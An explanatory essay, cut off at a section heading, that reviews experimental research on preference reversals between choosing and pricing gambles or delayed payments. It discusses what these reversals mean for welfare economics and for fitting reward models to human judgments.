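# When choices and valuations disagree: which should count as a person's preference, for welfare and for reward learning

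## The conflict between choosing and valuing, and why someone has to resolve it

A preference reversal occurs when a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher value on the option they rejected. Psychologists first documented it in 1971, using simple gambles. It matters to anyone who must work out from a person's answers what would be better for that person, such as an economist judging a policy or an engineer training an AI system on human judgments.

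Suppose Ruth can have one of two lottery tickets. One has a 90% chance of paying $10, the other has a 30% chance of paying $30, and a losing ticket pays nothing. Each pays $9 on average. Researchers call the first a P-bet, for its high probability of a modest prize, and the second a dollar bet, for its large prize. When a friend asks which she would rather play, Ruth picks the P-bet. Later the friend asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each ticket if she owned it, and she says $8 for the P-bet and $11 for the dollar bet. Her brother then has to collect one of the tickets for her, and he can't reach her. He should bring the P-bet if he goes by her choice, but the dollar bet if he goes by her prices.

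### Choice tasks, valuation tasks and an honest price

Ruth has answered a choice task, in which a person picks one of two or more options, and two valuation tasks, in which a person gives a number for what an option is worth. Choosing, pricing and rating are different elicitation modes, the kinds of question researchers use to learn a preference. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) define a valuation task more narrowly, as a request for the number that makes two options equally good. The number can be a probability, as when a researcher asks what chance of winning $30 would be as good as a sure $20. In the simplest version, it is a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. If Ruth's prices are honest, her certainty equivalent for the P-bet is $8.

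Sellers habitually ask for more than they would accept, so the prices they state may not be honest. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) introduced the usual remedy, which economists call the BDM procedure after its inventors. Ruth holds a ticket and names her minimum price. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer equals or exceeds her price, she sells the ticket for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, she keeps the ticket and plays it. Her price therefore determines whether she sells, but not how much she receives for the ticket.

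Suppose the P-bet really is worth $8 to her. If she names $10 and the offer comes out at $9, she keeps a ticket worth $8 when she could have had $9. If she names $6 and the offer is $7, she gives up for $7 something worth $8. Any price other than $8 costs her something on some offers and gains her nothing on the rest. The same argument in symbols: let *c* be her certainty equivalent, *s* the price she names, *u* her utility for money, and *F* the distribution of offers, with density *f*. Her expected utility from naming *s* is

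*V*(*s*) = *F*(*s*) · *u*(*c*) + ∫ *u*(*b*) *f*(*b*) d*b*, where the integral runs over all offers *b* above *s*.

The slope of *V* is *f*(*s*) · [*u*(*c*) − *u*(*s*)]. It is positive when *s* is below *c* and negative when *s* is above *c*, so the best price for Ruth to name is *c*, however much she dislikes risk.

It does assume that she is an expected-utility maximiser, someone who weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Karni and Safra (1987) proved in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods* that the design of many reversal experiments elicits certainty equivalents if and only if the respondent's preferences have this form. For anyone else, the best price to name depends on the whole game, including the random offer, and may differ from the sum they value as much as the ticket. Such a person could give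 Ruth's answers and still have transitive preferences.

### The discovery

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, predicted the effect from their earlier finding that people's choices between gambles followed the probabilities, while the prices they set followed the amounts to win or lose. They reasoned that, given a suitable pair, people would choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. One of their pairs consisted of a 99% chance of winning $4 (and a 1% chance of losing $1) and a 33% chance of winning $16 (and a 67% chance of losing $2), with expected values of $3.95 and $3.94.

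*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which people first chose between paired bets and later priced the bets one at a time. In the first, 173 male undergraduates made their choices, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They knew that nobody would play the bets. The second experiment used 49 pairs, again without real play, and asked for the highest price a person would pay to buy each bet.

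The third experiment was designed to rule out carelessness. Fourteen men took part one at a time, played the bets on a roulette wheel and sold them under the BDM procedure. They made their choices and set their prices three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider, and only the last answers counted. The bets paid in points, which converted to winnings of between 80 cents and $8.

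In the table, a standard reversal means choosing the P-bet and pricing the dollar bet higher, as Ruth does. An opposite reversal means choosing the dollar bet and pricing the P-bet higher.

| Experiment | Standard reversals, share of all pairs | Opposite reversals, share of all pairs | Share of P-bet choices that prices reversed | Share of dollar-bet choices that prices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
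| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers would produce occasional contradictions in both directions, so Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, a review of the research, treats the asymmetry rather than the number of contradictions as what needs explaining. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they had chosen a P-bet. Students also preferred the P-bets they chose about as strongly whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice. On a four-point scale of preference strength, the contradicted choices averaged 3.10 and the confirmed ones 3.06.

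The rate of reversals also depended on the wording of the valuation task. Selling prices for dollar bets averaged $3.56 above expected value in the first experiment, while buying prices in the second averaged 4 cents below it. Standard reversals were rarer in the second experiment. So it is ambiguous which price counts as Ruth's valuation, since she might well have offered less than $11 to buy the ticket she would not sell for less than $11.

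After the third experiment, the researchers interviewed eleven of the fourteen men and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only when the experimenter walked them through a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. Ruth, for example, would pay $11 for the dollar bet, since she says it is worth that. She would then swap it for the P-bet, which she would rather play, and sell the P-bet for $8. She would end up $3 poorer, hold neither bet, and have no stated reason to refuse another round.

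Two of the men would not change any of their answers. In a published interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had priced the riskier bet, which had the larger prize, at 550 points and the safer one at 400, but had chosen the safer one all three times. He conceded that this "shows my reasoning process isn't so good", but he could not tell which of his answers was the mistake. He thought pricing the riskier bet at 399 would have been false, because he would not part with it for that, and he would not have been happier playing it either. Pointing out the conflict and asking again may therefore not settle such cases.

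Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the effect outside the laboratory, among patrons of a Las Vegas casino who were betting their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1973). It appeared for bets with negative as well as positive expected value.

Economists had reasons to doubt all this. The early bets were mostly imaginary, and in the one experiment with real play, participants did not learn the exchange rate between points and dollars until the end. People who played every bet might also have felt richer as they went along and taken more risk. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments that they had, as Braga quotes them, "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They paid one group a flat $7. The other group played or sold bets for real money, but the experimenters paid out on only one task, drawn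 at random at the end, so that earnings would not build up.

Real money should have reduced the reversals if weak incentives caused them, but reversals became more common. People paid a flat fee put a higher price on the other bet in 56% of the cases where they chose the P-bet, compared with 70% for people who played for money. The opposite reversal was uncommon in both groups. Grether and Plott also suspected that the words "minimum selling price" prompted people to haggle out of habit, so they ran a version that asked for the exact sum at which a person would be indifferent between the bet and the money, but the reversal rate hardly changed. They concluded that the phenomenon was real and that standard preference theory could not accommodate it.

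Later sceptics had a little more success, reducing the rate of reversals but not eliminating them. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the stakes in 1982 and found reversals in 45% of P-bet choices, compared with the 67% Grether and Plott had found on the same four pairs. That same year, Robert Reilly lowered the rate by telling people the expected values.

The gap has usually run in the same direction since. O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 earlier experiments and 424 more from two recent papers. In roughly 70 to 80% of them, more people chose the safer option than the valuations implied. But they argue that such a gap doesn't by itself show that preferences differ between the two tasks, because noisy answers from people with stable preferences can also produce one.

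### Procedure invariance and what rests on it

Ruth's answers are a problem because of procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of eliciting preferences yield the same preference order. It should not matter whether we ask Ruth to choose or to price. This assumption was so ordinary that economists rarely stated it before 1971. Under it, Ruth's prices mean that the dollar bet is as good to her as $11 and the P-bet is as good to her as $8. She would rather have $11 than $8. If her preferences are transitive, meaning that these comparisons carry over from one to the next, she prefers the dollar bet to the P-bet, which contradicts her choice of the P-bet.

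At least one assumption behind this chain must be false, and nobody seriously doubts that Ruth prefers $11 to $8. Her preferences might be circular, or her prices might not be certainty equivalents, as Karni and Safra allow. Or procedure invariance might fail, so that the two tasks elicit different rankings from her, which is how Lichtenstein and Slovic interpret their results.

Welfare economics relies heavily on the assumption that a person's choices are consistent. Since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, economists have used revealed preference to infer preferences from behaviour. If a person takes *x* when *y* was also available, the analyst records *x* as preferred to *y*, and then uses such preferences to judge the person's welfare. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, points out that when choices are consistent, "*x* is revealed preferred to *y*" means only that the person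 picks *x* when offered the two, so the analyst can rank the options without any theory of what goes on in the person's head. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two ways to justify this. Some economists hold that choices are good evidence of a person's true objectives. Others hold that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whatever the reasons behind them. Both justifications require the choices to be consistent.

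Ruth's prices are real decisions, just as her choice between the bets is, because under the BDM procedure they determine whether she keeps or sells each bet. Naming $11 for the dollar bet commits her to keeping it if the offer is $9.50, and naming $8 for the P-bet commits her to selling it at that same offer. So she takes the dollar bet over $9.50, $9.50 over the P-bet, and the P-bet over the dollar bet. No ranking of the three produces all of those decisions, so someone told to "respect her choices" would still have to decide which one to set aside.

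Prices also matter in practice. Cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay for a benefit or accept for a loss. If someone destroyed both of Ruth's tickets, a court that compensated her at her own prices would award more for the dollar bet, which she had turned down.

A learned value model runs into the same difficulty. In reward learning, engineers use human behaviour or feedback to infer a function that scores outcomes, then train an AI system to score well on it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method as fitting a latent utility model to pairwise comparisons: each output *x* gets a score *r*(*x*), and the probability that a person prefers *x* to *y* rises with the difference *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*). *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that a single reward determines human preference.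 Ruth's answers show why, since a model fitted to her choices scores the P-bet higher, while one fitted to her prices scores the dollar bet higher. If engineers pool the two kinds of answer, the ranking may depend on how many of each they collected. Replacing Ruth with a language model as the judge does not avoid the problem, since in the experiment behind *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* four recent models often gave the same pair of answers as she did.

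### The possible answers

Ruth's brother could follow her choice. Choosing is the simpler task, it resembles the decision he has to make for her, and some experimental economists, including Freeman and colleagues, regard choices as the gold standard of measurement. He could instead follow her prices. Prices put every option on one scale, so comparing ten options takes ten prices rather than a full set of forty-five pairwise choices. They also give some idea of how much better one option is than another.

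A more cautious policy is to act only where her answers agree. Bernheim and Rangel propose a similar criterion, under which *x* is better than *y* for a person if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. This criterion doesn't rank Ruth's two tickets against each other, but it does rank both above a sure $5. That might not be enough for her brother to decide, because he has to bring her something. He could then treat her choice and her prices as two imperfect measurements of one underlying preference, estimate the error in each, and correct for it.

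Or he could follow neither and ask which ticket would leave her better off by some other standard, such as how she would feel while playing it or what she would want if she fully understood the odds. Some psychologists would tell him that Ruth had no preference before he asked, because she formed it while answering.

The brother cannot sensibly pick among these policies yet, because the merits of each depend on facts he doesn't have. He first needs to know whether Ruth would give the same answers tomorrow, since a conflict that comes and goes may be only noise. If it persists, he needs to know its cause. If the large prize inflated her $11 price, for example, he has a reason to give that price less weight and leave her choice alone. He can then decide which of her answers should count and see how much of a ranking they support, with or without a model of the distortion. The less of a ranking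 they support, the more attractive standards that bypass her answers become. Engineers who train a reward model have to go through the same steps before they can say what the model should predict, but unlike the brother, they can still change the questions.

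## Testing whether the disagreement is more than noise

Ruth gave each of her answers once. People who face the same question twice often answer it differently, so one choice and one pair of prices can't show that she ranks the tickets differently in the two tasks. Researchers have usually tried to solve this problem by asking many people and comparing the share who choose the safer option with the share whose valuations favour it. But noise alone can make these shares differ if one task is noisier than the other.

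### How one stable preference produces two different frequencies

O'Donoghue and colleagues model a person who compares a lottery with a sure sum *y*. The person has a single indifference value *y*\*, which here is their certainty equivalent for the lottery. Each answer adds a random error to that value. In a choice task, the person takes the sure sum if it exceeds *y*\* plus the error. In a valuation task, the person states *y*\* plus a separate error. Both errors average zero, but they can have different distributions, *F*c for choices and *F*v for valuations. If the same *y*\* lies behind both tasks, then

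- the probability of choosing the sure sum is *P*c = *F*c(*y* − *y*\*), and
- the probability of valuing the lottery below the sure sum is *P*v = *F*v(*y* − *y*\*).

The two probabilities are sure to be equal only if the two kinds of noise are identical, and there is no obvious reason why they should be.

Suppose a lottery is worth $9 to Omar, and someone offers him a sure $8 instead. His errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of $4 when he chooses between the two and $1 when he puts a dollar value on the lottery. The $1 difference between the lottery and the offer is a quarter of a standard deviation in the choice task and a whole one in the valuation task. He takes the $8 about 40% of the time (Φ(−1/4), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution) but values the lottery below $8 only about 16% of the time (Φ(−1)). If 100 people were exactly like Omar, all of them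 would prefer the lottery by the same amount in both tasks, but a researcher who tested them might conclude that choosing makes people more cautious.

Noise can also produce the asymmetry that researchers have taken as a sign of genuine reversal. If Omar's errors in the two tasks are independent, he takes the $8 while valuing the lottery above $8 about 34% of the time, and chooses the lottery while valuing it below $8 less than 10% of the time. Raising the offer to $10 reverses the asymmetry, because he now takes the money 60% of the time but values the lottery below $10 84% of the time. In both cases, his choices are noisier than his valuations, so the choice frequency is closer to one half.

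If the noise is symmetric, so that errors of a given size are equally likely in either direction, stable preferences put one limit on Omar's answers. When the offer equals *y*\*, the probability that he takes it and the probability that he values the lottery below it are both one half. Raising the offer can only raise both probabilities, and lowering it can only reduce them, so both must lie on the same side of one half. Omar could not, for example, take the $8 offer 60% of the time but value the lottery below $8 only 16% of the time. The same rule applies to choices between a P-bet and a dollar bet, with the difference in value between the bets replacing *y* − *y*\*.

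Even this limit depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose Omar's valuation error is −$2 four times out of five and +$8 the fifth time. The errors average zero, yet he values the lottery at $7 on 80% of occasions while preferring it to a sure $8. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga considers an asymmetric error that could easily arise in reversal experiments, in which a person loses concentration and names a random price between zero and the prize. Ruth's tickets pay $10 and $30, so someone who did this for both would price the dollar bet higher five times out of six, whatever their preference.

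### What a mixed population can show

Experiments usually pool people with different preferences, which loosens the limit further. Suppose one third of a group strongly prefer the sure sum, two thirds slightly prefer the lottery, and everyone's valuations are precise but their choices are noisy. The first third favour the sure sum in both tasks. The others value the lottery more highly, but by so little compared with the noise in their choices that they choose almost at random. About 67% of the group then choose the sure sum, while only 33% value it above the lottery, even though nobody's preference has changed between tasks.

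If the amount of noise also varies with what people prefer, stable preferences can produce a gap of up to 50 percentage points. To apply the same-side rule to a whole group, researchers must assume that noise is unrelated to preference and that preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. Even under these assumptions, the combinations of shares that stable preferences permit, which O'Donoghue and colleagues call the attainable set, make up half of all possible combinations.

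They also prove a result that undermines the usual comparison of shares. Under two further assumptions, that preferences have a single peak and that one task is consistently noisier than the other, the two shares are equal only if everyone favours the sure sum, no one does, or the sum matches the population's average indifference value. Researchers rarely know that value when they design an experiment, so they should expect unequal shares even if preferences are stable.

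### What the existing experiments show

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these limits to the experiments they had collected, 323 earlier ones (314 of them on preference reversals) and 424 recent ones. One of the two papers behind the recent experiments, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), by McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues, had raised a similar problem about another anomaly, the common ratio effect. In this effect, people switch from a safer gamble to a riskier one when both gambles' chances of winning shrink by the same factor. McGranaghan and colleagues argue that, without strong assumptions about noise, such choices reveal little about whether people have an underlying preference for switching.

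The usual test, whose null hypothesis is equal shares, rejects stable preferences in 67% of the earlier experiments and 55% of the recent ones. The table gives the results when the noise can differ between tasks. "Outside" means the observed shares fall outside the attainable set, and "rejected" means they do so by more than sampling error would explain.

| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Earlier experiments: outside | Earlier experiments: rejected | Recent experiments: outside | Recent experiments: rejected |
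|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences; symmetric preferences | 45% | 20% | 23% | 12% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | 16% | 9% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Symmetric noise | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

So even on the strictest of these assumptions, 80 to 90% of the experiments are compatible with stable preferences. This is limited evidence of stability, because the test misses many real differences. Suppose people are indifferent at $7 on average when they choose and at $9 when they value, so their preferences are not stable. If the experimenter offers $5, both shares fall below one half, and if the offer is $11, both rise above it. The test detects the difference only if the offer is between $7 and $9, which puts the shares on opposite sides of one half.

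### Following the same people across both tasks

The recent experiments allow a sharper test because the same people made the choices and the valuations. The data form 84 groupings averaging about 815 people each. Each grouping combines one valuation task with four or six versions of the matching choice, which vary the amount on offer. The analysts can use the choices to estimate the amount at which people would split evenly between the two options, then compare it with the average valuation. If preferences are stable and both preferences and noise follow normal distributions, the two amounts should be equal.

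O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stability in 65 of the 84 groupings (77%) with one method of estimation and in 69 (82%) with another. But the differences had no overall direction. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of groupings by the first method and 48% by the second. The direction depended on the kind of problem. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a lottery with two possible outcomes, and valuations tended to be more cautious when the lottery had three outcomes. Comparisons between two lotteries with two outcomes each showed no tendency either way.

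This is hard to reconcile with the standard view that people are simply more cautious when they choose. The estimates may also explain why that view seemed right. Choices were about twice as variable as valuations, and roughly 70% of the observations came from offers below the average valuation. As with Omar's $8, noisier choices would make people look more cautious at those offers.

The analysts also checked people whose own valuation nearly matched the offer. Because these valuations are noisy, we shouldn't expect people to split evenly when they choose. If the average person values a lottery at $9 and Omar says $8, his answer probably contains some downward error. His true value probably lies between the two, so he should take a sure $8 less than half the time. In the 1,748 observations of this kind, people took the safer option 55% of the time.

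A rejection in any of these tests may mean that preferences differ between tasks, or that one of the other assumptions is wrong. The valuations here were not symmetric, with a median $2.77 above the mean. That alone might make the average valuation differ from the value at which choices split evenly. Some theorists also drop the assumption that errors average out. In Shubatt and Yang's model, for example, complexity distorts the level of valuations. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence against the combination of stable preferences and normal, unbiased noise, but weaker evidence against stable preferences alone.

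### Repeating the questions

Repeating the choices lets researchers test stability without assuming a normal distribution. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, asked people to choose between a bet and various sure sums, several times each. They then estimated the sum at which each person would take the bet half the time. This sum is a value for the bet based only on choices, so they could compare it with the value the person stated.

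Their first experiment used a 70% chance of £15 as the P-bet and a 30% chance of £40 as the dollar bet. Each of 101 people made four choices between each bet and each of nine sums from £4 to £12, and eight choices between the two bets. Only ten people's choices between bets and sums implied values that contradicted their usual choice between the bets. Nine of the ten did so in the standard direction, but the largest discrepancy was only £1.50. People's choices were variable but mostly consistent with a single ranking, which counts against the idea that circular preferences cause most reversals.

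In the second experiment, 184 people faced two bets, an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. They stated a value for each bet four times under the BDM procedure, using a slider that started at zero. To help people be consistent, the researchers avoided mentioning prices, buying or selling, and mixed the valuation tasks with the choices. They used each person's median valuation of each bet, which should remove most of the effect of occasional erratic answers.

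| Source of the values | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals | Mean value of the P-bet | Mean value of the dollar bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices against sure sums | 12 people | 1 person | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Median of four stated valuations | 117 people | 1 person | £8.87 | £18.32 |

Symmetric noise around a stable preference can't account for this disagreement. Of the 184 participants, 144 chose the P-bet in most of their eight direct choices. If those 144 preferred the P-bet, symmetric noise would lead at most about half of them to give the dollar bet the higher median valuation, but 117 did. In addition, 85 participants chose the P-bet all eight times but valued the dollar bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay. Across the whole group, participants chose the P-bet 80% of the time, but only 14% of them valued it more highly. This 66-point gap exceeds 50 points,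 the loosest limit for stable preferences in O'Donoghue and colleagues' analysis.

The valuations were also consistent with one another. People who gave a high value to one dollar bet tended to give a high value to another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation between stated and choice-based values for the same dollar bet was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and valuing involve different mental processes, each fairly consistent in itself. They decline to say which reveals a person's true preference.

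They studied only two pairs of bets, both typical of reversal experiments, so their result doesn't conflict with the lack of an overall direction in the 84 groupings. The standard reversal may be strong for pairs like Ruth's and weak or absent for other comparisons. Shi (2025), in *Preference Uncertainty*, reanalysed their data and a separate data set using several models in which noisy utilities produce variable choices. Noise alone couldn't explain the reversals in any of these models.

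But noise does seem to explain some reversals. In *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, Collins and James (2015) had 60 people make 90 decisions each and varied the units in which people stated their valuations. In the usual version, a person held a lottery and named the cash they would accept for it. In the other, a person held cash and named the chance of winning at which they would swap it for a lottery. Collins and James fitted a model of noisy choice to each person's answers and compared the reversals it predicted with those they observed.

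With cash valuations, the model predicted standard reversals in 21% of comparisons and opposite reversals in 20%, but the observed rates were 45% and 3%. Its predictions were much closer with probability valuations, at 23% standard and 10% opposite reversals, compared with observed rates of 17% and 10%. Noise could therefore account for roughly the number of reversals seen when people answered in probabilities, but not for the excess of standard reversals when they answered in cash.

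Collins and James also estimated how cautious and how erratic each person was in each task. People who were erratic in one task tended to be erratic in the others, but a person's caution in one task did not predict their caution in another. When people answered in probabilities, their valuations agreed better with their choices, but they more often gave a plainly worse option the higher value. So an analyst who picks the pair of questions that produces the fewest conflicts may only have found two tasks with similar errors.

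### What data to collect

To find out whether a conflict is real, a researcher needs repeated choices and repeated valuations from the same people. Suppose Ruth's brother had been able to ask her everything five times, and she had picked the P-bet every time and priced the dollar bet higher every time. If she has one stable preference and symmetric noise, either all five choices or all five prices went against that preference. Each of those answers had at most an even chance, so the chance of all five is at most 1 in 32. With one answer of each kind, as he has now, that chance is at most 1 in 2, which is no evidence of a real conflict.

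This calculation treats the answers as independent. If Ruth remembers her earlier answer and repeats it, five answers may contain little more information than one. Loomes and Pogrebna therefore separated the repetitions with other questions. They also had to limit the number of questions, since an ideal design could require 400 or 500 choices for a single pair of bets. Their first experiment used 180 paid questions and took people 30 to 40 minutes.

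It also helps to vary the sure sums so that some lie above a person's likely indifference value and some below. A single sum can miss a real difference, but a range lets the researcher find the sum at which choices split evenly. The median summarizes repeated valuations better than the mean, which a few extreme prices can distort.

Large surveys can rarely ask this much of each respondent. One alternative is to ask each person to choose once between the good and a randomly drawn sum of money, then use thousands of answers to estimate how often people choose the good over each sum. Loomes and Pogrebna think this may be adequate for cost-benefit analysis, but it can't show whether any individual's choices and valuations agree. A compromise is to put the full set of repeated questions to only a subsample. If the respondents are annotators who judge AI outputs, this also helps check their consistency.

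## Finding out which answer is distorted, and by what

Suppose Ruth has answered every question several times, still picks the P-bet, and still prices the tickets at about $8 and $11. Her brother can stop treating the conflict as a slip, but he doesn't yet know what causes it. Her choices might be circular, in which case no set of prices could agree with them. Or they might fit a single ranking, with one or both of her prices too high or too low. The psychologists Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman published a way to tell these cases apart in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990).

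### A cash sum between the two prices

Their design adds a sum of cash, which the experimenters fix in advance. People choose between the two bets, choose between each bet and the cash, and price each bet. The diagnosis covers reversals in which the cash falls between the two prices. For Ruth, the cash could be $9.50. If her prices match her choices, she will take the dollar bet over $9.50, and $9.50 over the P-bet. But she has already chosen the P-bet over the dollar bet, so her three choices would form a cycle. Any other pair of answers means that at least one price disagrees with her choices.

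| $9.50 or the dollar bet? | $9.50 or the P-bet? | Diagnosis | Share of 104 reversals over delayed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar bet | $9.50 | Circular choices | 15% |
| $9.50 | $9.50 | Dollar bet overpriced | 55% |
| Dollar bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced | 12% |
| $9.50 | P-bet | Both prices out of line | 18% |

Suppose Ruth takes the $9.50 both times. Her choices are then consistent, with the cash first, the P-bet second and the dollar bet last. But she chose $9.50 over the dollar bet, which she priced at $11, so she overprices that bet relative to her choices.

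In their study of gambles, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed nearly two thirds of the diagnosed reversals to overpricing of the dollar bet alone, and no more than 10% to circular choices. The remaining quarter or so involved underpricing of the P-bet. The shares in the table come from their second study, which replaced the bets with delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. People tended to choose the sooner payment but put a higher present value on the later one. The later payment takes the place of the dollar bet in the table.

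They also addressed the objection that the BDM procedure elicits certainty equivalents only from expected-utility maximisers. They used an ordinal payment scheme, in which participants never sell a bet. The experimenter draws a pair of bets at random, and chance decides whether the participant plays the one they chose or the one they priced higher. Only the order of the two prices matters, so someone who would rather play the P-bet has an incentive to price it higher. Reversals remained common, so the BDM procedure can't be their only cause.

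### What a single cash sum misses

Li and Loomes (2022) pointed out two weaknesses in the diagnosis. It leaves out every reversal in which the preset sum lies above or below both prices. This excluded just under half of the reversals in the study of gambles, and 192 of the 296 in the study of delayed payments. The diagnosis also has no category for a person who overprices both options.

Suppose Ruth's repeated choices between each bet and various sums show that she finds the dollar bet as good as $7.50 and the P-bet as good as $7, but she still picks the P-bet when she chooses between the two. At $7.25, her choices go in a circle, because she takes the dollar bet over the cash, the cash over the P-bet, and the P-bet over the dollar bet. At $9.50, she takes the cash over either bet, and the analyst concludes that the only problem is her price for the dollar bet. The analyst has missed the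 circle and the fact that her $8 price for the P-bet is also too high by the same standard.

Li and Loomes therefore took one of the original pairs, changed the dollars to pounds, and asked every question four times. People chose between £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years. They also chose between each of these delayed payments and eleven immediate sums from £400 to £1,400, and used a slider to state the present value of each delayed payment. The payments were hypothetical. The results below cover the 102 people whose choices allowed an estimate of both values.

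| Source of the values | Mean value, sooner payment | Mean value, later payment | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices against cash | £879 | £892 | 38 people | 2 people |
| Median of four stated values | £1,245 | £1,500 | 47 people | 1 person |

As in the earlier work, most people stated higher values than their choices implied, and the gap was larger for the later payment. But replacing the stated values with values derived from choices removed few of the reversals. Of the 102 people, 70 chose the sooner payment over the later one at least three times out of four, but only 37 valued it more highly when their values were derived from choices between each payment and cash. Much of the conflict was therefore among the choices. Even when Li and Loomes ignored differences of £25 or less, 29 people had standard reversals and one had the opposite reversal.

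Loomes and Pogrebna had found very little of this with gambles, so applying either result to the other kind of option would be risky, especially since Li and Loomes studied only one pair.

### Different weights for the prize and the odds

If Ruth's choices do fit one ranking and her prices fit another, something about the two tasks must produce the difference. The classic explanation is that she gives the same features of the tickets different weights in each. In a simple version, she ranks a ticket that pays *x* with probability *p* by the score

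*p*^*a* · *x*^*b*,

where *a* is the weight on the odds and *b* the weight on the prize. The P-bet has three times the dollar bet's chance of winning, and the dollar bet has three times the P-bet's prize. The ratio of their scores is therefore 3^(*a* − *b*), and she ranks the P-bet higher exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. A modest shift in the weights between tasks is enough to reverse the order.

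Two principles explain why the weights might shift. The first, scale compatibility, is that a feature gets more weight when it has the same units as the answer. When Ruth sets a price, she answers in dollars, so the prize gets extra weight. Studies that track how people inspect gambles have found that people often reach a price or rating by starting from the feature closest to the answer scale and adjusting from there. The second principle is the prominence effect, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988: the more important attribute gets more weight in choice than in a task that asks for a matching value. People can choose an option for a simple reason, such as "it's more likely to pay", but to name an equivalent they have to trade one attribute off against the other. If the odds are the more important attribute of a gamble, the prominence effect favours the P-bet in choice.

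Suppose *a*/*b* is 1.2 when Ruth chooses and 0.8 when she sets prices. A sure sum *c* has the same score as a ticket when *c* = *x* · *p*^(*a*/*b*). The choice weights make the P-bet worth $8.81 and the dollar bet $7.07, while the pricing weights make them worth $9.19 and $11.45. Ruth prices both bets above the values her choices imply, and the gap is much larger for the dollar bet. Loomes and Pogrebna found the same pattern with gambles, and Li and Loomes found it with delayed payments. The pattern fits less well with Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's report that people underpriced P-bets.

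Researchers can test scale compatibility by changing the units of the answer. Ruth could be asked what chance of winning $40 would be as good to her as each ticket. The odds should then get the extra weight, so her valuations should favour the P-bet. *Reducing preference reversals* (Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence. Butler and Loomes found in 2007 that such valuations favoured the P-bet even more than direct choices did. In 1990, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky had used a slightly different task. They asked people what chance of winning the larger prize would make the two bets equally good, and found no reversals. They suggested that scale compatibility favoured the P-bet in this task and prominence favoured it equally in direct choices.

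That explanation holds only if the two effects are equally strong, and they aren't always. In 1993, Fischer and Hawkins asked people about apartments that differed in rent and in distance from campus. Rent was the more important attribute, and the valuation task also asked for a rent, so prominence gave rent extra weight in choice and the matching units gave it extra weight in valuation. More people favoured the cheaper apartment in choice (55%) than in valuation (31%), so prominence was evidently the stronger effect here. An analyst who knows only the units of the answer therefore can't predict the size, or even the direction, of the gap between the two tasks.

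According to salience theory (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2012), the weights shift because people compare a bet with different things when they choose and when they price. Ruth sees both tickets when she chooses, but when she prices the dollar bet she compares it with having nothing, which makes the $30 prize stand out. If so, reversals should become rarer when people price each bet with the other in view. Two preregistered experiments, one with eye tracking, tested this and found no change in the rate of reversals.

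### Hiding the purpose of the questions

In health economics, the same conflict can affect how officials divide a public budget, because they use people's valuations of health states to compare treatments. One common way to measure these valuations is the standard gamble. A person compares living in some state of ill health for certain with taking a treatment that might restore full health or kill them. The researcher varies the chance of success, usually through a series of choices, until the person finds the two options equally good.

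Although the method consists of choices, it may still be open to the distortions of valuation tasks. A respondent who sees only the chance of success move up and down soon realises that the aim is to find a point of balance. Fischer and colleagues argued in 1999 that people give the more important attribute extra weight when they think the task is to separate two options, and less when they think it is to equate them. If that is right, a series of choices with an obvious purpose should produce answers like those of a valuation task.

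Pinto-Prades and colleagues compared ordinary series of choices with series whose purpose was harder to detect. A researcher can hide the purpose by asking one question about each health state in turn before returning to the first. By then, the respondent is unlikely to connect the new question with the earlier answer. Reversals between the standard gamble and direct choice were less common when the purpose was harder to detect, and also among people with more precise preferences. So the form of the question doesn't fully explain the reversals, because people can answer a question that looks like a choice as though it asked for a valuation.

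### Misreading the pricing procedure

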